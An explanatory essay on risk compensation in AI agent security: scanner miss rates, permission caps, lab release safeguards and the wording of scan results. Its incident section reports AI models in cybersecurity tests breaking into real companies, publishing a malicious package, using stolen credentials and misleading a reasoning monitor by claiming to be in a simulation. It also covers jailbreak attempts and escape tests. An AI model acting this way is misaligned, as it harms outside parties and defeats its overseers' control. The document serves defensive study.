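The scanner alone would have cut the expected loss by $16 a month, but granting the payment rights adds $196 to it, so the offset (the added loss divided by the saving) is 1,225%. If the developer would have granted the rights without the scanner, there is no offset, and the scanner cut the expected monthly loss from $1,000 to $200.

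The payment rights could still be worth the added loss of $196 a month. If they save the developer $300 worth of work a month, the developer comes out ahead on average. The added loss is measured from the $4 row because the developer could keep the scanner without granting payment rights. Measuring it from the old $20 would slightly understate the cost of the permission. The $20 row is the right baseline only if the developer would remove the scanner when they couldn't use it to allow payments.

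### Five conditions for a justified grant

A new permission is easier to justify if all of the following are true:

1. The check covers the hazard that the permission creates.
2. The developer knows the check's miss rate for that use.
3. The worst loss does not grow faster than the risk falls.
4. The decision takes account of everyone who would bear the loss.
5. The check adds to earlier safeguards instead of replacing them.

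#### Coverage

The scanner in the example looks for hidden instructions in incoming mail. Once the agent can pay bills, it can also pay a forged invoice that contains no hidden instructions, or pay a genuine one twice. If such mistakes happen in 1% of months and cost $2,000 on average, they add $20 a month to the expected loss, and a better scanner wouldn't prevent them.

Longer runs can create a similar gap. OpenAI warned in July 2026 that steps that look acceptable individually can add up to an outcome nobody would approve, and it paused internal use of a new model after such incidents. A check that judges one action at a time may therefore be a poor reason to leave an agent running overnight.

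#### Miss rate

The scanner's 20% miss rate comes from attacks on an agent that could only handle e-mail. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss comparing the cost of defeating a safeguard with the attacker's resources, but note that this cost is often very hard to estimate. The attacker's potential reward matters too. Someone who wouldn't spend a week trying to read a stranger's mail might do so for $49,000. If the larger reward doubled the number of successful hijackings, the expected loss would rise to $400 a month.

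Small tests add more uncertainty. If the developer tried 30 attacks and 6 got through, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 39%. At 39%, the expected loss is about $390 a month. Nobody knows a miss rate exactly, so this condition, taken literally, would forbid almost every new permission. A developer can instead ask whether the permission would still be worthwhile at the highest plausible miss rate.

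#### Worst loss

In the example, the chance of a hijacking falls by a factor of 5 while the possible loss grows by a factor of 50. To keep the expected loss at $20, the scanner would have to block 98% of hijackings instead of 80%.

This condition can be too strict, because it ignores the benefit of the permission. It can also be too lenient. Without the scanner, the company has about a 22% chance of losing $1,000 at least once in a year. With the scanner and payment rights, it has about a 5% chance of losing $50,000. A small company might easily survive the first loss but go bankrupt from the second. If the scanner blocked 98% of hijackings, the average loss would be no higher than before, but a bankrupting loss would still be possible. Developers should therefore also ask whether they could afford the worst case.

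#### Who bears the loss

If the money in the account belongs to a client, the developer saves $300 worth of work while the client bears the extra $196 of expected loss. The savings still exceed the added loss, but the client may reasonably object. The developer should at least tell the client the worst case and agree with them on who would pay for it. A hijacked agent could also send fraudulent messages to everyone in the address book, and those people are harder to consult and may never learn where the messages came from.

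#### Earlier safeguards

Developers can drop an earlier safeguard if the new arrangement as a whole protects at least as well as the old one on the tasks the agent will now do. For example, developers who approved prompts without reading them probably became safer with auto mode. But developers seldom know what a safeguard was catching until it is gone, so it makes sense to keep the old one for a while and count the problems it catches that the new check misses.

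### Labs that release models in exchange for safeguards

AI companies make a similar exchange when they release a model. Anthropic's Mythos-class models are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026, the company gave the first of them only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and said it hoped to give everyone access to such capabilities once its safeguards were strong enough. That June, it released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

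Fable 5 has classifiers that detect requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities into a competing one. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead. Anthropic released the same underlying model without the cybersecurity classifiers as Claude Mythos 5, but only to approved organisations. Anthropic accepted the risk of a general release because it had new safeguards, which is deliberate risk compensation.

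The safeguards covered the hazards well. General release mainly adds the danger of misuse by malicious users, and the classifiers target the most serious kinds. Anthropic deliberately made them cautious, so they also block harmless requests, but they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

The miss rate is less certain. The classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, but nobody was trying to evade them in that test. In more than 1,000 hours of work, participants in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats the safeguards on many different requests. The UK AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards one in a brief test. These results suggest that the classifiers stop most people, but they don't show how often a skilled and patient attacker would succeed. Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak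 is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time. To do this, it requires business customers' data to be kept for 30 days, which reduces privacy for people who never misuse the model.

For the public, the classifiers replaced the earlier restriction on access. The people most at risk from a successful attack, such as patients of a hospital whose computers stop working, had no part in the decision to release the model. The release may still be right, because millions of people may benefit from the model. But the case for it depends on how well the classifiers resist attackers, which Anthropic's tests measured least precisely.

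Competition can also change when a company is willing to release a model. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported in March 2026 that Anthropic had narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model. Under the revised policy, it could stop delaying if it no longer believed it had a significant lead. A company that releases a model for this reason is responding to its rivals, and its safeguards may not have improved.

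#### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company moves a model from research to internal use and then to public release. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a model has to pass a safety review before each move, and the review covers both the model and its safeguards.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust the model to behave well. Once employees use the model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. Before allowing this use, the company tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and whether monitors can follow its behaviour. It also adds classifiers against misuse and generally requires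 employees who use Codex to turn on Auto-review.

This process addresses coverage by requiring new checks for each new kind of access. An offline test environment can't protect a company once the model has left that environment. But like Anthropic's general release, internal use replaces a hard boundary with classifiers and monitors that sometimes fail. The review therefore has to show that these softer safeguards are good enough for the access the model is about to get.

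One way to show this is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because companies can't yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

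Reviewers also need the power to refuse approval. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony from Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's safety committee, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of models. This is only limited evidence that the reviews are strict enough, but it shows that they can lead to something other than approval.

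### What happened when testers assumed containment

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real companies during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access. It ran them without the classifiers that normally block hacking, to measure their full abilities. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says this is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". But the test environments were misconfigured, and the models could reach the internet.

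Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public site for installing Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. The model then used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and gained access to several hundred rows of live data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it identified the target as real. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

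This isn't a pure case of risk compensation, because Anthropic turned off the classifiers to measure accurately, not because the test environment felt safe. But turning them off was acceptable only if the tests were contained, and neither Anthropic nor the company that built the tests had noticed that they weren't. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense".

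The break-ins harmed outside companies, which could not have warned the testers. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three companies in the original report, and neither had detected the intrusion. Anthropic learned of the break-ins only by searching the records of 141,006 test runs.

Some additional safeguards would have helped more than others. Anthropic later found in tests that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked all three main incidents, and auto mode's classifier would have blocked two. A monitor that reviews a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's repeated claim that it was in a simulation.

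The testers also could not count on the model to stop by itself. In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. Its September analysis was less favourable to the models. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A developer who relaxes a safeguard because a model behaved well in earlier tests may be relying on behaviour that those tests never properly challenged.

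### Limits that don't depend on the check

#### Permission caps

A cap on what an agent can do limits the damage even when the check fails. In the invented example, a cap of $4,000 a month on payments would bring the expected loss back to $20, and a cap of $1,000 would reduce it to $8. The developer could also restrict payments to existing suppliers, so a hijacker would also have to compromise one of them. The agent could still pay most ordinary bills, and the worst case would no longer threaten the company.

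Caps can limit when an agent has access as well as how much it spends. An agent that pays bills on the first of the month doesn't need access to the account on other days. Anthropic has cut the number of people and programs with permanent access to its model weights and customer data, and its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. OpenAI has also reduced permanent privileges, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

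Time limits matter especially when harm can happen faster than people can respond. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the company took 2.5 hours to stop the work. OpenAI can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but a payment can go through in less time, so a cap on payments would still be worth having.

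#### Separate approval for new rights

A developer can raise a cap as easily as they set it, so someone else should approve important new permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder compare this to a bank's safe-deposit box, which needs two keys held by different people, so that a single mistake or deception is not enough to open it. For an agent that makes payments, one key could be the scan and the other could be approval from the owner of the account it would pay from. A clean scan would let the developer apply for payment rights, and the account owner would decide whether to grant them.

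The approval should cover particular actions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there. Permission to log in to a bank account to check the balance shouldn't count as permission to transfer money. OpenAI took a similar approach after its summer security problems, when it restored a more limited way for models to run code and assessed individual workloads before letting them resume.

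People may be less careless about granting an agent new permissions than about approving its commands. Claude Code users rejected plans far more often than individual requests, and decisions about new permissions are more like plans because they are rare and have lasting consequences. A company should keep these decisions rare so that approvers don't start clicking through them.

#### Review after a clean scan

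Developers are probably most tempted to grant new permissions just after a clean scan, so that is a good time for a review. The reviewer can remove permissions that the agent hasn't used and check which of the remaining ones the scan tested. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of systems that save time by remembering an old authorisation decision, because someone may have changed the permissions in the meantime. The same concern applies to scans, so a scan run before the agent could make payments can't justify letting it make them.

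After the incidents, Anthropic told its testing partners to verify the isolation of a test environment before every evaluation. It also wants them to first have the model try to escape, without internet access and under close human supervision. OpenAI ran such escape tests on a larger scale before it resumed frontier training, and *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company's strongest models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. A developer can test payment rights more cheaply by connecting the agent to an account holding $10 and sending the agent forged invoices.

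The reviewer should also check whether the scan covered everything it was meant to. Anthropic's first search of its test records missed a set of runs that had internet access, and the company found the fourth incident only when gathering records for outside investigators. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. Most developers can't search that widely, but they can make each new permission expire, perhaps after 30 days, and renew it only after a scan that includes attacks on that permission.

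## How scan results and safety dashboards should be worded

A developer who reviews an agent's permissions after a scan may see little more than a word, a colour or a score. The word "safe" can easily create false assurance. Better wording could affect how much freedom the developer then gives the agent, though it won't make the scanner catch more.

### What a clean result means

Suppose a marketplace offers 10,000 agent add-ons, and 5% of them are malicious. A scanner catches 80% of the malicious add-ons and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

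| | Flagged | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Harmless | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 875 | 9,125 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,125 clean add-ons, 100 are malicious, or about 1.1%. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

*P*(malicious | clean) = (0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.011.

The scan has cut the risk of a single add-on from 5% to 1.1%, which is a real improvement. But developers often install many add-ons. If an agent has 50 clean ones, the chance that at least one is malicious is

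1 − (1 − 0.011)^50 ≈ 42%.

Without a scanner, a developer who installed ten add-ons would have a 40% chance of getting at least one malicious one. If the scanner makes the developer comfortable enough to install 50 instead, the overall risk is no lower than before, but a screen with 50 green ticks doesn't show this.

These figures assume that the add-ons are independent, which they may not be if one attacker has published several. They also depend heavily on how common malicious add-ons are. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, 2026) studied 67,453 skills on ClawHub, the public marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw. ClawHub's automated review had judged 206 of them (0.3%) malicious. An earlier audit, which the paper cites, found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 (12%).

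| Share of add-ons that are malicious | Chance that a clean one is malicious | Chance of at least one among 50 clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.06% | 3% |
| 5% | 1.1% | 42% |
| 12% | 2.8% | 76% |

The 0.3% and 12% figures come from different times and methods, so neither is a reliable estimate for today. But they show that a "clean" label from the same scanner can mean very different things. A tool that gives developers a probability should also give the share of malicious add-ons used to calculate it.

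### How people read good news

Some patients also mistake accurately worded medical screening results for guarantees. *Psychological costs of inadequate cervical smear test results* reports that almost a quarter of women with a normal smear result wrongly thought it meant they definitely didn't have cervical cancer.

Such misunderstandings don't always lead to harm. Petticrew, Sowden and Lister-Sharp (2001) reviewed research on screening and wrote that evidence of false reassurance after a missed case was "hard to find". There were exceptions, including a study of women whose breast cancer could already be felt as a lump. Those whose biopsies were delayed by a negative mammogram were more likely to have cancer in their lymph nodes. But a British study found that missed diagnoses didn't affect patients' outlook. Similarly, evidence that software developers misread a result doesn't show that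 they act on the mistake.

The browser padlock is a closer parallel to a scan result. For decades, browsers displayed it when a website used HTTPS, which encrypts the connection so that outsiders can't read or change the data on its way. The padlock doesn't show whether the people running the website are honest.

*It builds trust with the customers* (von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, 2022) reports a survey experiment in which 1,880 American Chrome users looked at a picture of an unfamiliar online shop. The address bar contained a padlock, a "tune" icon like those used for settings, or no icon, chosen at random. Participants later saw Chrome's information panel, with a message that the connection was secure.

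| Outcome | Padlock | Tune icon | No icon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would probably continue with the order | 74% | 53% | 50% |
| Mentioned the padlock or its absence | 44% | 23% | 26% |
| Would continue, among those who mentioned it | 89% | 21% | 17% |
| Would continue after seeing the panel, among those same people | 94% | 78% | 78% |

Only 11% of participants knew that the browser padlock meant a secure connection and nothing else. Another 59% expected a secure connection along with other protection, and 30% expected only other things, such as protection from phishing. Carroll reports in *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?* that only 5% of UK adults understand the padlock.

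Von Zezschwitz and colleagues conclude that browsers should explain connection security in the panel, where there is room for precise wording. But the last row of the table suggests that precise wording isn't enough. The panel was accurate, yet it made many more people willing to buy from a shop they knew almost nothing about. Some had probably worried that a criminal could intercept their card details, and the panel rightly reassured them. But the panel would have looked the same for a fraudulent shop with an encrypted connection. Accurate reassurance about one danger can apparently make people less worried about others, so a scan result should also name the dangers the scan didn't cover.

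People may pay less attention to security signs when nobody is asking about them. In an older banking experiment that von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite, all the participants entered their passwords even when the padlock was missing. In another, people were more likely to click on phishing links or enter passwords on phishing sites when they saw signs of HTTPS. These results suggest that people overlook missing security signs but can still be harmed by the reassurance of visible ones.

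Google announced in *An Update on the Lock Icon* (Chromium Blog, 2023) that Chrome would replace the padlock with the tune icon that September. Google had already redesigned the padlock in 2016 because people misunderstood it, and the 11% figure came from research five years after that redesign. By 2023, more than 95% of page loads in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS, and so did nearly all phishing sites, so the padlock no longer helped people tell phishing sites from legitimate ones. Chrome kept its warnings about unencrypted connections.

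A marketplace could do the same by dropping its green badges and displaying only problems, but this would work only if it scanned every add-on. Chrome can detect whether each connection is encrypted, but if a marketplace has skipped some add-ons, a missing warning could mean either that the scanner found nothing or that it never ran.

### How developers use warnings

Developers know more about software than most shoppers, but they also misread security messages. In *Security Notifications in Static Analysis Tools*, Tahaei, Vaniea and colleagues (2021) gave 132 participants four pieces of vulnerable Java code and asked them to pick the right fix for each. Some saw notifications from one of two static scanners, SpotBugs or SonarQube, while the rest saw only the number of the faulty line.

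| What participants saw | Share who chose at least one wrong fix |
|---|---|
| SpotBugs notifications | 67% |
| SonarQube notifications | 86% |
| Line number only | 96% |

SpotBugs users did significantly better than those who saw only the line number. Most of that improvement came from one difficult piece of code, which wrote sensitive data to a log, and good wording made little difference to the other problems. Two thirds of SpotBugs users still made at least one mistake. Tahaei and colleagues also cite a finding from Google that 75% of the bugs its developers reported in a static analysis tool were misunderstandings of the tool's notifications.

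Better-organised reports may help more. *Interpretable Vulnerability Detection Reports* (Mamede, Campos and colleagues, 2025) compared its own structured reports with the output of two existing tools, CodeQL and Amazon Q. Each structured report explains what the flaw is, where it is, why it matters and how an attacker could use it. It also suggests and explains a fix, and lists the tools that produced the report. With these reports, the 25 developers in the experiment needed 67% of the usual time and wrote more correct fixes.

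The wording may not be the only reason developers were faster with the structured reports. Those reports also included a ready-made fix, whereas the CodeQL report that Mamede and colleagues use as an example had none. A good fix should make developers faster however well the rest of the report is written.

Both studies tested warnings about real flaws. Neither measured what people conclude from a clean result, which gives a developer nothing to fix. The studies support clear structure and concrete advice, but they can't show whether listing untested dangers would make anyone more cautious.

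Concrete advice also worked in a much larger experiment with the general public. In *Nudging Online Security Behaviour with Warning Messages* (van Bavel and Rodríguez-Priego, 2016), 5,065 people in five European countries bought something from a mock online shop. Those who first saw a message about how to protect themselves behaved more securely than the control group. A message about possible losses worked no better than one about possible gains.

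The messages mostly didn't improve what participants said they knew about preventing cyberattacks. This is encouraging for people who write scan results, because developers may follow a good instruction without understanding Bayes' rule.

### What current tools tell developers

ClawHub has used at least three words for a good result: "Benign", "Clean" and "Pass". OpenClaw defines the last two carefully, with "clean" meaning "no blocking issue was found" (*API and trust*) and "Pass" meaning "No visible issue above low risk was found" (*Security Audits*). It also tells users that an audit is no guarantee.

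ClawHub's review mainly checks whether a skill's contents and the access it requests match its description, so a skill that openly requests a great deal of power can pass. The label "Benign" overstates this result, because someone who sees it could reasonably think that ClawHub has established that the skill is harmless. When both VirusTotal and ClawHub's own review return "Benign", the skill installs without a warning. CertiK's *Skill Scanning Is Not a Security Boundary* describes this case better, saying that "Neither system found a clear issue".

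Some labels don't match the text below them. The automated reviewer labeled ClawHub's *Moltcops Skill* (2026) "benign" with medium confidence, although it couldn't fully verify what the bundled script did when it ran. A label of "incomplete" would have been more accurate.

ClawHub is also inconsistent about the word "safe". The audit in ClawHub's *Skill Assessment* describes a skill as one that "appears safe to install". But ClawHub criticised another scanner's documentation for labelling scores from 0 to 20 "SAFE" and recommending automatic approval, and advised users to treat a clean scan as "one signal, not a guarantee". That criticism was right, because developers who follow such a recommendation give an AI system more freedom based on the scan result alone.

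#### Power and malice

One of ClawHub's better ideas is to separate risk level from audit status. Risk level describes how much power a skill has, and audit status indicates how the user should respond. For example, a skill that publishes posts may have a medium risk level because it can act through the user's account, even if it isn't malicious.

SkillSpector, a scanner from the chip company NVIDIA, combines its findings into what NVIDIA describes as a score from 0 to 100 with severity labels and "clear recommendations". According to BestHub's *How NVIDIA’s Open‑Source SkillSpector Secures AI Agent Skills Before Installation*, a critical finding adds 50 points, a high one 25, a medium one 10 and a low one 5, with a 30% increase for executable scripts. The label is "SAFE" up to 20 points, "CAUTION" up to 50 and "DO NOT INSTALL" above that.

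By this formula, a skill without scripts that has one critical problem scores 50 and gets "CAUTION", while a skill with six medium problems scores 60 and gets "DO NOT INSTALL". Many developers would rather have the six medium problems, but the score doesn't show whether it comes from one critical problem or several medium ones.

A high score may also reflect a skill's purpose. Koc and colleagues describe two skills that scored 100 even though ClawHub rated them clean. One copies meeting notes to the user's computer, and the other handles health data. Both openly require access to sensitive information. A score of 100 may be a fair warning about that access, but "DO NOT INSTALL" sounds like an accusation of wrongdoing.

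Combining several scanners' results into one grade would hide even more, including which scanner found a problem. Koc and colleagues compared SkillSpector, VirusTotal and a static scanner. No two of them agreed on more than 10.4% of the skills that either had flagged, and 82% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. Much of the disagreement arises because the scanners look for different things, so a developer worried about hidden instructions needs to know which one flagged a skill.

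Developers still have to decide whether to install a skill, so a single recommendation can be useful. OpenClaw publishes one verdict for each skill along with the separate findings. This seems a reasonable compromise, provided the verdict isn't worded as a measurement of total safety.

#### Missing results

A check that never ran can look like a clean result. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub displays "No VirusTotal findings" when it has no counts from antivirus engines to summarise. A developer could easily think that dozens of engines had examined the skill and found nothing.

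Missing results can mislead researchers too. In the ClawHub data, SkillSpector flagged 14 of the 206 skills that the marketplace judged malicious and had no result for the other 192. Counting those 192 as misses would give a miss rate of 93%, but that figure would mostly reflect the gap in coverage, not how well the scanner works.

Other ClawHub pages handle this better. The audit in OpenClaw's *ClawLens* states that SkillSpector did not run and why. ClawHub's *Repository Health Score* lists the types of problem SkillSpector looks for. It also shows which optional commands users can skip if they don't want the skill to contact GitHub.

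#### npm audit and AILuminate

The npm audit command compares the packages in a JavaScript project with a database of known vulnerabilities. If there are no matches, it prints "found 0 vulnerabilities". This is much better than "safe", but "0 known vulnerabilities in 214 packages" would be better still, because the database can't include a flaw that nobody has reported.

MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent in its AILuminate benchmark. In version 1.0, most grades depended on how a model's rate of unsafe answers compared with that of reference models. A grade of Good therefore meant that a model was about as safe as the reference models, and the same grade could describe a different level of safety if those models changed. The benchmark tested answers in a chat, so even an Excellent grade was no reason to let the model send e-mails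 or make payments.

### Rules for wording a result

No published experiment seems to have tested any of the following rules on people who build agents. Studies of other people support some of the rules, and the rest are inferences from how the checks work.

| Rule | Closest evidence | Status for agent builders |
|---|---|---|
| Name what the check covered, what it didn't cover and what failed to run | People read extra promises into the padlock | Inferred |
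| Give the miss rate and the size of the test | The calculation for clean add-ons | Inferred |
| Avoid "safe" and single overall grades | People misread the padlock and normal smear results, and scanners measure different things | Inferred |
| Give the date and version | None from experiments | Inferred |
| Name the permissions that the result doesn't support | None from experiments | Inferred |
| Give a concrete next step | Experiments with shoppers and with developers fixing flaws | Partly tested on other developers |

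The rule about coverage has fairly good support, because people consistently assumed that the padlock covered more than it did. Listing what the scan covered may not correct this, since the Chrome panel described the connection precisely and still made people trust the shop. The results should therefore name the most serious danger that the scan left out. Any list of omissions should be short and specific to the agent. For an e-mail agent, "This scan did not test malicious e-mails" is useful, but a page of every conceivable attack is not.

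Miss rates should be reported with the sample size because a small test leaves the true rate uncertain, as with the scanner for the bill-paying agent. A scanner that missed 5 of 25 malicious add-ons could plausibly have a true miss rate as high as 39%, whereas one that missed 40 of 200 probably misses no more than 26%. At a 39% miss rate, an add-on marked clean in the earlier example would be malicious 2.1% of the time, nearly twice as often as at the measured 20%. The result should also briefly describe the test, since a scanner may do worse on add-ons unlike those tested.

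It probably matters little whether a tool reports that it caught 160 of 200 malicious add-ons or missed 40. Van Bavel and Rodríguez-Priego found no advantage in emphasising losses, although they studied warnings, not miss rates. Reporting the misses is still better, because a developer deciding how much freedom to give an agent needs to know what gets through. Claims such as "makes your agent 80% safer" are worse than either because they leave out the initial risk.

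The case against using the word "safe" is stronger than the case for any particular replacement. Almost a quarter of women took even "normal", a milder word, as a guarantee. "No known malware found" is narrower and should be harder to misread, but it would need testing. An overall grade can also hide a bad result on one danger behind a good result on another.

A scan result should include the date and the version scanned, because both the add-on and the scanner change. An add-on that was clean in June may have a new version by July, and a scanner that looks for known malware may recognise more of it a month later. Without a version number, a result can seem to apply to code that nobody has scanned.

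The rule that scan results should name the permissions they don't support granting is the one most directly aimed at risk compensation, but it has the least evidence behind it. ClawHub comes close to following it by telling users that their own judgement matters most for tools that can, for example, run commands or access production systems. A scanner that can see an agent's settings could be more specific. If the agent can make payments and the scan didn't test for forged invoices, the result could list payment rights as a permission the scan doesn't support granting.

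### Rewriting a scanner message

ClawHub's *Secureclaw Scanner*, a listing for a package of security prompts, opens with a warning that ClawHub has flagged the skill as suspicious. Two badges below the warning read "Benign", one with "high confidence". The warning came from a simple text search that found a phrase attackers use to make an agent ignore its instructions. The skill quotes this phrase to tell agents to reject it.

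**Before**

> Skill flagged — suspicious patterns detected
>
> VirusTotal: Benign
>
> OpenClaw: Benign (high confidence)

**After**

> **Secureclaw Scanner 1.0.4 found no known malware in this skill on 1 December 2026.** Two files contain a phrase common in prompt injection, which the skill quotes as something to reject. The scan covered known malware, written instructions and requested access. It did not test whether an agent follows the skill's prompts during an attack. In a June 2026 test, this scan missed 40 of 200 malicious skills. We recommend keeping your current limits on terminal and network access, because this skill gives the agent advice but cannot block anything.

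The scan date and test figures are invented. The new version is longer than the badges but much shorter than ClawHub's full listing, which already contains most of this information further down. In its assessment, ClawHub warns that the skill's prompts can't enforce anything and should not replace isolation or human approval. This warning should be near the top because it is probably the most important fact for a developer who is about to loosen an agent's permissions.

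### Rewriting a dashboard panel

Dashboards need more careful wording than single messages because a manager may see only the dashboard. The example below is invented and uses the rates from the earlier calculation.

**Before**

> **Agent security: A (96/100)**
>
> 50 add-ons scanned. 0 threats. All clear.

**After**

| Customer e-mail agent | Status on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scan results | 50 of 53 add-ons scanned, no findings |
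| No result | 3 add-ons, because the scanner could not open their files |
| Changes since the scan | 4 add-ons have new versions |
| Misses in testing | 40 of 200 malicious add-ons |
| Chance that at least one of the 50 is malicious | About 42%, if 5% of add-ons on the marketplace are malicious |
| Not tested | Malicious e-mails and forged invoices |
| Permissions this result does not support | Making payments, sending e-mail without approval |
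| Next step | Remove add-ons the agent doesn't use, then scan the 3 without a result and the 4 new versions |

Both panels could describe the same agent. A manager who saw the first might approve payment rights immediately, while one who saw the second would at least know that the scan gave no reason to. The 42% will surprise people, and some will object that the 5% is only an assumption. The dashboard can then show a range, or omit the probability and keep the number of misses, but omitting the misses as well would bring back the original problem.

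The next step begins with removing add-ons because this lowers the risk even if the scanner never improves. Going from 50 add-ons that scanned clean to 10 cuts the chance that at least one is malicious from 42% to about 10%.

### If nobody reads the caveats

Many developers will ignore the small print. In the padlock experiment, von Zezschwitz and colleagues asked people where they would click to learn more about the shop's security. Only half of those who saw the padlock clicked on it, and 40% of those who saw the tune icon clicked on that. The researchers had explicitly asked these people to look for more information, so a busy developer would probably look less often.

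This is a good argument against putting "Safe" in large letters and the limits on another page, but a weaker one against better wording, because the label itself can include the most important limit. A developer who reads only "No known malware found" still learns roughly what the scan did, while the label "Benign" may be false.

Some limits work even if nobody reads the scan report. A company's form for requesting payment rights could reject code scans as supporting evidence and require a relevant test instead. Permission caps also work without readers. Where the possible damage is large, these measures are more dependable than dashboard wording.

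### If caveats put developers off

Honest wording could also make a useful tool less popular. Without the padlock, the share of people willing to buy from the online shop fell from 74% to 50%, although the shop was legitimate. Developers might likewise abandon a scanner if its reports kept mentioning its failures, or choose a competitor that promised safety.

In an invented example, 100 developers would each install 10 add-ons without a scanner, and 5% of those add-ons would be malicious. With a scanner, 1.1% of the add-ons they install are malicious. If the scanner's wording is candid, 10 of the developers stop using it and go back to installing unscanned add-ons.

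| How developers respond to the scanner | Malicious add-ons installed with reassuring wording | Malicious add-ons installed with candid wording |
|---|---|---|
| They install 10 add-ons each, whatever the wording | 11 | 15 |
| They install 30 each with reassuring wording and 15 each with candid wording | 33 | 20 |

The right wording depends partly on the amount of risk compensation, which nobody has measured for agents. If developers don't take more risk because of the scanner, candid wording does harm by driving some of them away. But if reassuring wording leads them to install many more add-ons, candid wording is clearly better, even though it drives away a tenth of the scanner's users.

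Some evidence suggests that few developers would abandon a tool over more cautious wording. Tahaei and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers who received security warnings and advice from a programming library wrote more secure code and found the library no harder to use. Participants in Tahaei and colleagues' own study liked detailed notifications, especially ones with examples. When Google tested a neutral icon in Chrome, people opened the site controls more often and expressed no confusion, according to the Chromium Blog. However, none of these studies tested a tool that displayed its own miss rate, and such a tool could be harder for a company to sell.

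A long list of minor findings is more likely to drive people away than one clear limit. ClawHub hides low-confidence findings from its public summary so that users can concentrate on the useful ones. This is sensible, though the summary could also state how many findings are hidden and link to them.

A marketplace could test the rules cheaply by randomly assigning developers to see different wordings of the same result. Researchers would compare how many add-ons each group installed, which permissions they granted and how many people stopped using the scanner. They could limit the trial to add-ons that experts had already examined by hand, so that reassuring wording wouldn't create much risk. A short quiz could show whether developers understood the result, but the permissions they grant matter more, since van Bavel and Rodríguez-Priego found that a message can change what people do without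 changing what they know.
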